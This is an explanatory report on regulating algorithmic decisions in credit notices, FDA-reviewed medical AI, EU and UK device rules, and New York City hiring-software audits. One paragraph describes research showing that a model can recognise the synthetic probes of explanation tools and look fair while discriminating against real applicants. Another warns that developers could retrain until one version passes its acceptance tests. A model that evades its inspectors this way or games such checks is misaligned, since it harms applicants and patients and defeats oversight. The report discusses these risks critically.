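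Newer models don't have fixed points to subtract. Many lenders use gradient-boosted trees, which combine hundreds of small decision trees. In such a model, heavy card use may matter a lot for someone with a short credit history and very little for someone else. The model outputs a single score, so the lender has to divide the applicant's shortfall among the characteristics that jointly caused it. A common solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

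The calculation starts from a reference record, such as that of an approved applicant. The lender replaces some of its characteristics with the refused applicant's and runs the model again. Let v(S) be the number of points lost when the characteristics in the set S come from the refused applicant and the others come from the reference. The share of the loss assigned to a characteristic j is:

φ<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

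Here n is the number of characteristics, the sum covers every set S that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of characteristics in S. The last bracket is the extra loss when j joins the characteristics in S. The factorials give the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the characteristics in S come before j. The formula therefore adds the characteristics one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the extra loss that j causes. The shares always add up to the whole loss.

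Suppose a lender compares a refused applicant with a group of approved ones. Her high card use alone would lower her score by 10 points and her short credit history alone would lower it by 30, but together they lower it by 60. If card use is counted first, it accounts for 10 points and short history for the other 50. If short history is counted first, it accounts for 30 and card use for the other 30. Averaged over the two orders, card use accounts for 20 points and short history for 40, so short history is the principal reason for the refusal.

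Now suppose the lender compares her with another group, whose members use their cards less and have shorter histories. Against this group, high card use alone lowers her score by 40 points, short history alone lowers it by 20, and both together lower it by 60. The order makes no difference this time, so card use accounts for 40 points and short history for 20. The principal reason for the refusal is now card use, although the applicant, the model and the decision have not changed.

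A notice with room for four reasons would list both factors in either case, so the switch would do little harm here. It matters when a model has more relevant factors than the notice can list, because a factor that drops in the ranking can be left out. Having more factors also makes the calculation harder. Ten characteristics have 1,024 combinations, which a computer can run easily, but a thousand have 2<sup>1,000</sup>. Lenders therefore estimate the shares from a sample, use shortcuts that work for decision trees, or group related variables before the calculation.

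### How much the reference group matters

The example exaggerates how neatly the reasons swap places, but the effect can be large. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, created artificial credit records with known default risks and trained a model on them. In each of five runs, they took 400 refused applicants and divided each applicant's shortfall among six groups of characteristics, including card debt, missed payments and age of credit file. They compared the refused applicants first with a broad sample of people who had just passed, then with the people in the same narrow band of scores whose records the model treated as most similar. The leading reason changed between the two comparisons for 32% of refused applicants.

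By contrast, replacing the trained model with the true risk formula changed the leading reason for only about 7%. A lender that worked only on making the model more accurate would therefore not have reduced the larger source of variation. In one case, chosen because the change was unusually large, the applicant was using 53% of the available card limit and had a seriously overdue account. Average card use in the broad sample was also 53%, so in that comparison card debt contributed almost nothing to the shortfall and missed payments accounted for most of it. The more similar people had all missed payments too, but they used only 27% of their limits on average, so card debt became the leading reason when the applicant was compared with them.

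The borrowers were simulated, and Sudjianto and Burakov deliberately built in factors that interact, so 32% isn't an estimate for any real lender. They also measured changes in the first reason, not in a list of four. Still, the result is a problem for an inspector because both groups consisted of people who had narrowly passed, which is the first kind of comparison that Regulation B's interpretation suggests. Comparing people with all applicants, its other suggestion, could change the reasons again.

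Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the pass mark, because the notice is supposed to tell people why the lender refused them instead of approving them. They examined a method for writing notices that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later sought to patent. The method allows a reference near the pass mark, but its published example used a profile that was better than most on every measure. Comparing applicants with that profile might show them how to become excellent borrowers without explaining why they fell short of approval. Shanklin and colleagues are right, but the simulation shows that requiring a reference near the pass mark still leaves more than one to choose from.

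Dividing a joint effect can also hide the most useful reason. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a short history and high card use raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit enquiries by 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method assigns 2 each to short history and card use, so a notice limited to two reasons would name missed payments and enquiries. Correcting the card use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor named. If the credit bureau had recorded the card balance wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

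### Tools that disagree and tools that mislead

Shapley values are only one way to explain a model, and different methods can explain the same prediction differently. In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named this the "disagreement problem". They found that it was common and that data scientists who ran into it had no principled way to choose between methods. Many relied on the one they knew best. A lender facing the same problem might choose the method whose reasons are easiest to defend.

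A dishonest lender could go further and build a discriminatory model that two popular explanation tools would make look fair, as Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020. These tools feed a model many artificial records and measure how its output changes, but the records often don't resemble those of real people. The model can learn to recognise them and respond harmlessly while still discriminating against real applicants. An inspector who read only the explanations would see nothing wrong. Newer tools use more realistic records, which makes this trick harder, but the lender still controls the model, the tool and the reference group.

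In work published from 2022 onwards, the research organisation FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tested commercial and open-source tools on models built for consumer lending. The results were more encouraging, as some tools reliably identified characteristics that mattered to a model's decisions, even when the model was complex. But quality varied, no tool was best at everything, and the results depended on how carefully people used the tools. This supports what the CFPB's examiners asked of the car-loan companies, since a lender can't assume that a tool that worked on someone else's model will work on its own.

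The tests can also disagree. Suppose a model deducts 50 points from anyone who has a recent missed payment, a card at its limit, or both. An applicant has both, but the lender's notice mentions only the missed payment. One common test, called sufficiency, checks whether the stated reason would be enough by itself. The notice passes because the missed payment alone triggers the deduction. Another test, comprehensiveness, checks whether removing the stated reason would make a difference. The notice fails because the applicant would still lose 50 points for the card.

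Shanklin and colleagues prove that these tests, and a third that checks how well an explanation predicts changes in the score, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that researchers should not expect one correct measure of faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour. The right test depends on what the explanation claims and how people will use it. For an adverse action notice, the law settles part of this by forbidding lenders to leave out a principal reason. An applicant who fixed the missed payment but not the card would still be 50 points short, so the notice should name both problems. It would then pass both of the simpler tests.

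### Simple models, tested explanations or a route to approval

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on models that people can read directly, which would avoid most of these difficulties. In a widely read 2019 paper, Rudin argued that an explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead. Rudin also disputed that readable models are much less accurate when the data are well-organised facts such as income and payment history. In a 2018 competition run by FICO, an American credit-scoring company, a team that included Rudin built a readable model that predicted about as well as the complex ones.

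This position fits both laws well. A lender with a readable model can see which factors it scored and how, and can describe the procedure it "actually applied" without guessing. An applicant can check each entry, and an inspector can look for a suspicious one. But a readable model doesn't settle how to rank the reasons. In the earlier example's second comparison, the two effects added up as they would on a scorecard, and a different reference group could still have reversed their order. The competition also used only about ten thousand records and a couple of dozen characteristics, and a lender with millions of customers may gain more from a complex model. Some of that gain could go to people whom a scorecard would wrongly refuse. It would be reasonable to make the lender demonstrate that gain before it gives up a model that anyone can read.

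Other researchers, and most companies selling explanation tools, would keep the complex model and test its explanations for faithfulness. This lets a lender use the most accurate model it has, but the applicant then depends on a test that someone else chose and ran. Regulators could make this approach more trustworthy by setting the reference group and the test themselves. They could also test explanations on cases where the reason for refusal is known. An examiner could take records that the model approves, worsen one characteristic until the model refuses them, and count how often the notice names that characteristic. This would not cover refusals with several causes, but it would give lenders a measurable target, which the 2025 examinations did not.

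The third approach is to tell people what would have changed the decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations, called counterfactuals, in 2017 to inform people without revealing the model. Of the three approaches, this is the closest to what the CJEU suggested. Suppose the applicant in the first comparison needs 25 more points to pass. If she brought her card use down to the group's level, she would lose only the 30 points for her short history instead of 60 in total, and she would get the loan. The Shapley ranking puts her short history first because it has the larger effect, but she can only wait for it to lengthen.

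The counterfactual is more useful to someone who wants to borrow, but it could mislead someone who wants to contest the decision. If the credit agency had wrongly recorded a fifteen-year credit history as a two-year one, a letter that mentioned only card use would lead the applicant to pay down a card when she should be disputing the record. Such a letter could also breach American law, which does not let a lender omit a principal reason just because the applicant can't change it. And a lender that gave weight to nationality could truthfully tell a refused applicant that a higher income would have secured the loan, without revealing that applicants of other nationalities didn't need a higher income.

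There are usually many possible counterfactuals, and someone has to choose among them. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a tool that gives applicants some of that choice. In its example, a person turned down for credit asks what would change the result, then specifies that their age must stay the same, which leaves only one option. The example uses census records about income rather than real loan applications. For some complex models, the tool relies on a simpler model that imitates the original, so a change that would reverse the simpler model's decision might not reverse the lender's.

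That weakness is easy to detect, which is the best argument for counterfactuals. Nobody can observe whether short history "really" accounts for 40 of 60 lost points, because the answer depends on a method of division. But anyone with access to the model can enter the application again with lower card use and see whether it passes. An American notice could therefore list the principal reasons, as the law requires, and add one change that the lender has confirmed would lead to approval. In Europe, where the applicant may contest the decision, the letter should also include the data used, so that the person can look for mistakes. (It would not tell them that an equally accurate model might have approved them.)

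An applicant may spend six months paying down a card, and by then the lender may have a new model or a higher pass mark. The letter should therefore give a date until which the lender will approve an applicant who makes the stated change, if nothing else in their record gets worse. Lenders may resist making this promise, but without it, applicants could pay down debt to meet the criteria of a model the lender no longer uses.

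## AI in medical devices and hospitals

In the United States, a company that sells medical software usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the first sale, and again before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Makers of AI devices therefore used to face another review each time they retrained a model. If they left the model unchanged, it could become less accurate as scanners, patients and treatments changed, and *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) notes that fixed models can endanger patients too. Since the end of 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes along with the device, instead of reviewing each change separately. The value of such a plan depends on how well the maker can test whether the retrained model still works.

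### Three routes to the American market

Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. These have no predicate, so the maker must show that the device itself is safe and effective. Premarket approval, the strictest route, is for the highest-risk devices, such as artificial heart valves, and usually requires clinical trials.

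FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reports that the FDA had cleared 96% of the 1,247 AI-enabled devices then on its list through the 510(k) pathway. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that the list had grown to 1,614 devices by September 2026, and that none of them used generative AI.

Clearance by similarity suits thermometers better than AI software. If a new thermometer works the same way as an old one, another clinical trial would add little information. But two programs that detect bleeding in brain scans may have been trained on scans of different patients from different scanners, so the success of the first is weak evidence for the second. Manufacturers submit test results, often from stored scans, but 510(k) doesn't require them to test the device prospectively on people.

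*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of predicates, each cleared because it resembled the one before. This has happened with simpler products. In the 1990s the FDA cleared a pelvic mesh partly because it resembled a product that another company recalled in 1999. The newer mesh stayed on sale and served as a predicate for others.

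### A plan for future changes

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides the plan into a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

The description of modifications lists each change the maker intends to make, and the FDA recommends keeping the list short and specific. One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious X-rays up the radiologist's queue. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model to catch more misplaced tubes and to extend it to other X-ray machines. If the maker also trains the model to detect collapsed lungs, the maker needs a new submission, even if the model does this equally well, because the plan didn't include that use. The description must also specify whether updates install automatically and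 whether every hospital will get the same version.

The modification protocol sets out how the maker will carry out and test each change. It covers where new data will come from, who decides the correct diagnosis, and how the maker will keep the test data away from its developers. It lists the parts of the model that may change and the events that trigger retraining, such as observed drift in the data. It fixes the metrics, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance. It also describes how the maker will install the update, inform users and monitor the results.

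In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, against the original device. The maker also has to consider the changes together, because retraining for one group of patients could undo an earlier improvement for another.

If the retrained model meets every criterion, the maker can release it without asking the FDA again. If it fails one, the maker must record the failure and not release the update, unless it can trace the problem to something unrelated to the plan. If the maker establishes the correct answers by a different method from the one specified in its protocol, it will probably need a new submission, even if the new model performs well.

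The plan therefore contains a small performance standard for one product. The maker proposes the pass mark, but the FDA must accept it before anyone has seen the new model's results. The recruitment software company that set its own pass mark at 55% faced no such check. A rival seeking 510(k) clearance must also compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one the maker later updated under the plan, which guards against longer chains of predicates.

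In its webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), the FDA stressed that predetermined change control plans are optional. Of 168 AI devices it authorised in 2024, 28 had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

### A retrained model for lung scans

Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, from CT scans. It came to market through the De Novo route with a change control plan. The first version used only the scan. The second version adds another neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If this information is missing, the program falls back on the first version.

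Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The team includes staff of the maker, IMVARIA. The new version's sensitivity (also called recall) had to be significantly above 30%, and its specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears, significantly above 80%. For both measures, the team also had to rule out a fall of more than ten percentage points from the first version.

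The first version found 34 of the 83 patients (41.0%), and the second found 37 (44.6%). The true change in sensitivity was probably between a loss of 1.2 percentage points and a gain of 9.1. Specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%, though the true change could also be a similarly small loss. The update passed, although the improvement could easily be due to chance.

Suppose the retrained model had instead missed seven of the 34 patients found by the first version and picked up two others. It would have found 29 of the 83, a fall of six percentage points. With so few patients, the true fall could plausibly be about twelve points, which is over the ten-point limit, so IMVARIA would have had to record the failure and keep selling the first version.

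The 30% minimum is also stricter than it looks. To be significantly above 30% at the usual 5% level, a model has to find at least 33 of the 83 patients, or about 40%. The first version found 34, so the second could find at most one fewer and still pass. The 30% figure makes sense only for Fibresolve's use, which is helping doctors decide whether a patient needs an invasive test. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues cite a diagnostic yield of about 36% for one such test, a biopsy taken through the airways. The same minimum would be far too low for a melanoma app that tells people whether to see a doctor.

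The ten-point margin is harder to defend because if each update only had to stay within ten points of the last one, four updates could lower a device's sensitivity from 90% to nearly 50%. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous version.

### Testing for drift

The Fibresolve test used records that doctors collected between 2005 and 2018 from 300 patients at two American centres. Testing both versions on the same patients made the comparison fair, but it couldn't show how well either version works on the scanners and patients of 2026. If both had become less accurate since 2018, the new version would still have passed.

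Drift is a gradual change in the data a model receives or in how well it performs. In its guidance, the FDA asks device makers how they will keep their test data current and avoid learning too much about a test set they use repeatedly. Makers depend on methods for detecting drift that are still imperfect. They can easily compare this month's scans with last year's, because they don't need the diagnoses to do so. But a shift in the scans may be harmless, and a model can get worse without an obvious shift.

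Measuring performance directly takes longer. Suppose a hospital has ten misplaced feeding tubes a month, and the software's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. After six months, the software would have missed about 12 of 60 misplaced tubes instead of 6. That is roughly when the drop would begin to stand out from chance. A maker that pooled data from fifty such hospitals would have sixty cases in less than a week, but if the cause was one hospital's new X-ray machine, data from the other forty-nine would hide the drop. Good monitoring has to cover pooled data, individual hospitals, and subgroups of patients.

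Retraining with the same procedure can also produce a better or worse model each time. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) proposes that developers state in advance how often a training run will miss its acceptance criteria. Otherwise, a developer could keep retraining until one version passed. If a poor procedure has a 10% chance of passing by luck, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one pass. The FDA's guidance recommends recording failures, so an inspector could find the failed attempts, but it doesn't recommend stating an expected failure rate in advance.

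Generative AI will make this harder, since a medical question may have many acceptable answers and developers increasingly use a second language model to grade them. A 2026 FDA discussion paper raises the question of how to evaluate such a grader. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) says the FDA paper doesn't settle what evidence would support an update chosen using the grader, and proposes an independent clinical evaluation.

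### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can kill a patient within days. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic patient records, released a model that repeatedly scores patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The test used AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, on which random guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

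The Epic sepsis model caught 33% of sepsis cases at the standard alert settings, and only 12% of its alerts were correct, according to the summary in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. The second figure is low mostly because sepsis is rare. Of 1,000 hospital stays, 70 involve sepsis, and the model catches 23 of them. If its specificity is 83%, it also raises false alarms for 17% of the other 930 stays, or 158. Only 23 of the 181 alerts, or about 13%, are then correct. Even if the model caught twice as many cases with the same specificity, more than three-quarters of its alerts would be wrong.

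Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would reduce false positives, as Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported. It would, but the model would also catch fewer sepsis cases, and it was already missing two-thirds of them. The dispute was partly about how to define sepsis. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A hospital buying the model would have needed to know which definition Epic had used.

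Later tests at other hospitals gave mixed results, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a combined AUROC of 0.65, so chance alone does not explain the poor result at Michigan.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and measured AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version. It did better than the old version at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

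The score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many patients or give staff far too many alerts. The AUROCs count each visit once, and their range fell to between 0.72 and 0.83 when the researchers evaluated every individual score over the whole stay. The researchers also had to exclude patients who developed sepsis before the model could give a reliable score. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total.

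All four sites had tuned the model first, so the study doesn't measure how it performs at hospitals that skip tuning. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

Monitoring such a model is difficult because its alerts change what doctors do. The study's definition of sepsis depended partly on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics. If a false alarm prompts those orders, the patient may later count as a sepsis case and the alarm as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which suggests the effect was small here. A hospital that relies on a dashboard of "correct" alerts would also need to check for such a rise.

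### Recalls of devices the FDA had cleared

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, mostly for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices whose public documents reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective tests, or granting clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming evidence.

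A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), supports a weaker version of this finding. Of the 903 devices it followed, makers had recalled 2.6% of those with a reported clinical study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those whose documents left it unclear. However, devices that combined software with hardware had far more recalls than software alone, and a hardware fault such as a bad battery is unrelated to whether the model has clinical evidence. After adjusting for hardware and other differences, the study estimated that devices with missing information about clinical studies had a recall rate about 39% higher, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to 252% higher.

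Whether a device has a reported study is also a crude measure of the evidence for it. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, 13 of the 43 recalled devices in its sample had reported a study, but only four of those reports described the study's design and only one gave results by sex.

Ren and colleagues searched American reports of adverse events and safety notices from 18 European countries. They found that problems with how people used a device were among the strongest warning signs, although this estimate is uncertain. Such problems can arise when a hospital uses a device in a setting its maker never tested. Devices in the European notices also had a higher risk of recall. Regulators could routinely combine these sources to investigate sooner.

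Recalls are a poor measure of drift. Someone has to notice a fault before the maker can correct it, and a model that misses a few more cancers each year may never cause an obvious incident. *From Bench to Bedside* describes the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, which discusses monitoring plans to detect drift. Without such monitoring, a low recall rate could mean that a device works well or that its faults have gone unnoticed.

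### Software outside device review

Some hospital software never goes through FDA review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software, including billing and scheduling programs, from the legal definition of a device. It also exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA also seldom examines models that hospitals build for their own use.

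It is not always clear which hospital software the FDA regulates as a medical device. Hospitals installed the first Epic sepsis model without FDA clearance, but in 2022 guidance the agency treated software that warns of sepsis as a device. When software falls outside FDA regulation, a hospital's own testing may be the only protection, and smaller hospitals often lack the staff for it.

The exemption for advice is based on the assumption that doctors who can see the reasons for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. If they don't, a maker can avoid review by providing an explanation that does not protect the patient.

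### Biased advice and the value of explanations

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised experiment that tested a similar assumption for medical images. Hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. In some cases, they also saw advice from an AI model. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, for example by making one more likely to diagnose pneumonia in older patients. The clinicians were slightly more accurate when they saw sound advice and clearly less accurate when they saw biased advice.

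Some clinicians also saw a heat map, which highlights the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model. The heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, which could have alerted clinicians to the problem, but seeing them did not restore the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. The experiment tested only one style of explanation and used written cases, whereas a doctor with a real patient might take more care or have less time. Still, it gives regulators good reason to doubt that showing doctors a model's reasons is a sufficient safeguard.

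Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that explanations of individual AI decisions, such as heat maps, offer false hope. A heat map shows which part of an image influenced a model's output, but not what the model detected there. A bright patch over a lung could mean that the model detected pneumonia or merely the edge of a tube. Doctors have to infer which, and they tend to assume that the model relied on what they would have looked for themselves. The researchers also pointed out that doctors already use treatments they don't fully understand. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without knowing exactly how it relieves pain, because studies had shown that it worked. The researchers concluded that regulators should require rigorous testing on varied patients at different hospitals, and stop treating explanations as evidence that an individual decision is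 right.

Sandeep Reddy and others replied that medicine needs both testing and explanation. A test gives an average over many patients, but a doctor has to decide about one patient, who may differ from everyone in the test. Doctors also have to justify treatment to patients and courts, and a program's good average performance is a weak justification to give a patient who has lost a kidney. The comparison with paracetamol is also imperfect, because a program may perform differently when a hospital buys a new scanner, whereas a drug molecule stays the same.

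The sepsis model suggests that testing and explanation serve different purposes. External testing revealed that the model performed badly, which no explanation of a single alert would have shown. But Wong, Currey and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's inputs, which included antibiotic orders. The model was therefore partly detecting that a doctor had already begun treatment. Similarly, researchers who examined AI systems for detecting Covid in chest X-rays found in 2021 that the systems relied partly on markings outside the lungs.

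Explanations are probably most useful to developers and inspectors, who have time to look for patterns across thousands of cases. A maker that claims its explanations help doctors catch errors at the bedside should have to prove it in an experiment like Jabbour's. Until makers do, the FDA would do better to focus on checking how their devices were validated.

### Europe's two sets of rules

In Europe, the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act both apply to many AI medical devices. Under the Medical Device Regulation, makers can assess the lowest-risk devices themselves, but an independent organisation called a notified body must check devices in Class IIa and above. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually belongs in at least Class IIa. An AI device that needs this check is also a high-risk system under the AI Act, so its maker must satisfy both laws on matters such as data,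 robustness and human oversight. A single conformity assessment can cover both laws, but the maker must still meet all the requirements of each.

In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) report that some manufacturers have responded to the device rules by delaying or cancelling products, and that some say they are considering leaving the European market. Cobbaert works for Philips, a large manufacturer. In December 2025 the Commission proposed that the AI Act's high-risk requirements should no longer apply directly to medical devices. In the Digital Omnibus, the Parliament and the Council instead kept medical devices under the Act and delayed the start of these requirements to August 2028, but the Commission may limit those that device law already covers equally well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones.

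The AI Act and medical device law also differ on updates. The AI Act lets a provider define future changes at the first assessment and make them later without a new one. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this description must be. The Act also calls a change that requires reassessment a "substantial modification", a term with no direct equivalent in device law. A maker could therefore retrain a model in a way that one law allows without reassessment and still need a new assessment under the other. Freyer and colleagues say that the cost of reassessment often leads makers to freeze their models.

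The Commission's proposed reform of device law, which was still under negotiation in autumn 2026, would introduce change control plans like the American ones. Freyer and colleagues welcome this but point out that a plan can cover only changes the maker foresees, which excludes systems that learn continuously in use. SAGES, an American society of surgeons, also supports the approach, arguing in *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* that without well-designed plans, regulatory delays could keep improvements from patients.

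Other parts of the reform would loosen controls. Makers could rely more on evidence that doesn't come from patients, such as computer simulations, whereas Lee and colleagues want American makers to do more clinical testing. Hospitals could also share software they had built themselves, which is exempt from the usual conformity assessment, and could keep using it for ten years after a commercial equivalent appeared. Freyer and colleagues warn that a company could avoid the assessment by supplying its software through a hospital. Patients need the same evidence that a tool works even if a hospital has good reasons to build one that no company sells.

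### Britain's AI Airlock

In 2024, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, opened the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox where it works with companies and the health service to test how existing rules apply to real products. Participating companies still have to obtain the usual approval afterwards. The first group included a service that monitors AI systems in hospitals for drift, so the regulator could study the monitoring method before deciding what to require of all companies. Testing a few products a year is slow, but it may produce better rules than writing them before the methods exist.

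In 2023, Britain also joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing five principles for change control plans. Since June 2025, British law has required manufacturers to monitor devices more closely after sale. Later that year, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare, with England's Patient Safety Commissioner as deputy chair.

The government created the commissioner's post after a 2020 inquiry into pelvic mesh and two drugs found that the health system had dismissed patients' complaints for years. Mesh patients could connect their pain with an operation they remembered, but people often don't know that software helped to read their scan or set their place in a queue, so they are unlikely to report its mistakes. Requiring hospitals to tell patients when AI contributed to a decision would be a useful addition to any system for monitoring drift.

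## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City already requires employers to tell job applicants when software will assess them. The requirement is part of Local Law 144, which the city council passed in November 2021 and the city began enforcing in July 2023. The law was the first to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. Unlike the AI Act, it has rules that specify which statistic an auditor must calculate.

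### Which tools count and what employers must do

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend people for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website, including the number of applicants in each group and how they fared.

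Employers must tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that they will use the tool and what it will assess. A standing notice on their careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

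The law applies only if the tool will "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined this narrowly to cover only employers that rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight, an interview 40% and references 20% isn't covered, but would be if it moved one percentage point from the interview to the score. Outsiders can't see these weights, and many employers probably never write them down.

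*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) examined the public comments on the department's rules. Civil society groups frequently asked the department to remove the "substantially assist" condition because employers could use it to exempt themselves. The department kept the condition, as industry wanted.

### How the audit came down to one ratio

The law describes a bias audit broadly, as an impartial evaluation that includes testing for unequal effects by sex, race and ethnicity but is not limited to it. The department's rules then set a minimum, which consists mostly of one calculation:

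impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a program screens CVs and selects 200 of 400 applicants from one group and 60 of 200 from another. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the second group's impact ratio is 0.30/0.50, or 0.60. The rates would match if the program selected 100 people from the second group.

American enforcement agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of discriminatory impact. In the example, meeting it would mean selecting at least 80 people from the second group. Local Law 144 sets no threshold. It requires the employer to publish the 0.60 but allows it to keep using the program unchanged. The department notes in its guidance that other discrimination laws still apply. In one of the department's examples, a tool that scores applicants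 for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so some of the gap could be due to chance, but the employer would comply with Local Law 144 either way.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good workers. A program that chose applicants at random would be useless, but its ratios would be close to 1.00 in a large sample. A ratio of 0.60 might come from testing a skill that the job needs, which an employer could use as a defence under American discrimination law. The audit doesn't have to collect evidence on this. It also doesn't have to cover age or disability, so the recruitment software that found only four in ten suitable applicants over fifty could get a clean result in New York.

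For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this comparison can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The impact ratio, which here is the women's rate divided by the men's, is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, and the ratio is 0.25.

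The rules also let employers share an audit that pools their data, which can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose the employer with the ratio of 0.60 joins others that together selected 1,800 of 3,600 applicants from the first group and 900 of 1,800 from the second. The pooled selection rates are 50% and 48%, and every employer in the pool can publish a ratio of 0.96.

### What the published audits contain

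For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, 53% of which included at least one ratio below 0.80.

About three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records. The department set no requirements for test data, and some of it could not have shown how the tool treats real people. One audit generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate.

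Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. The auditor leaves these people out of the ratios and reports only how many there were. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference they could make. If a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies in this range:

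s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

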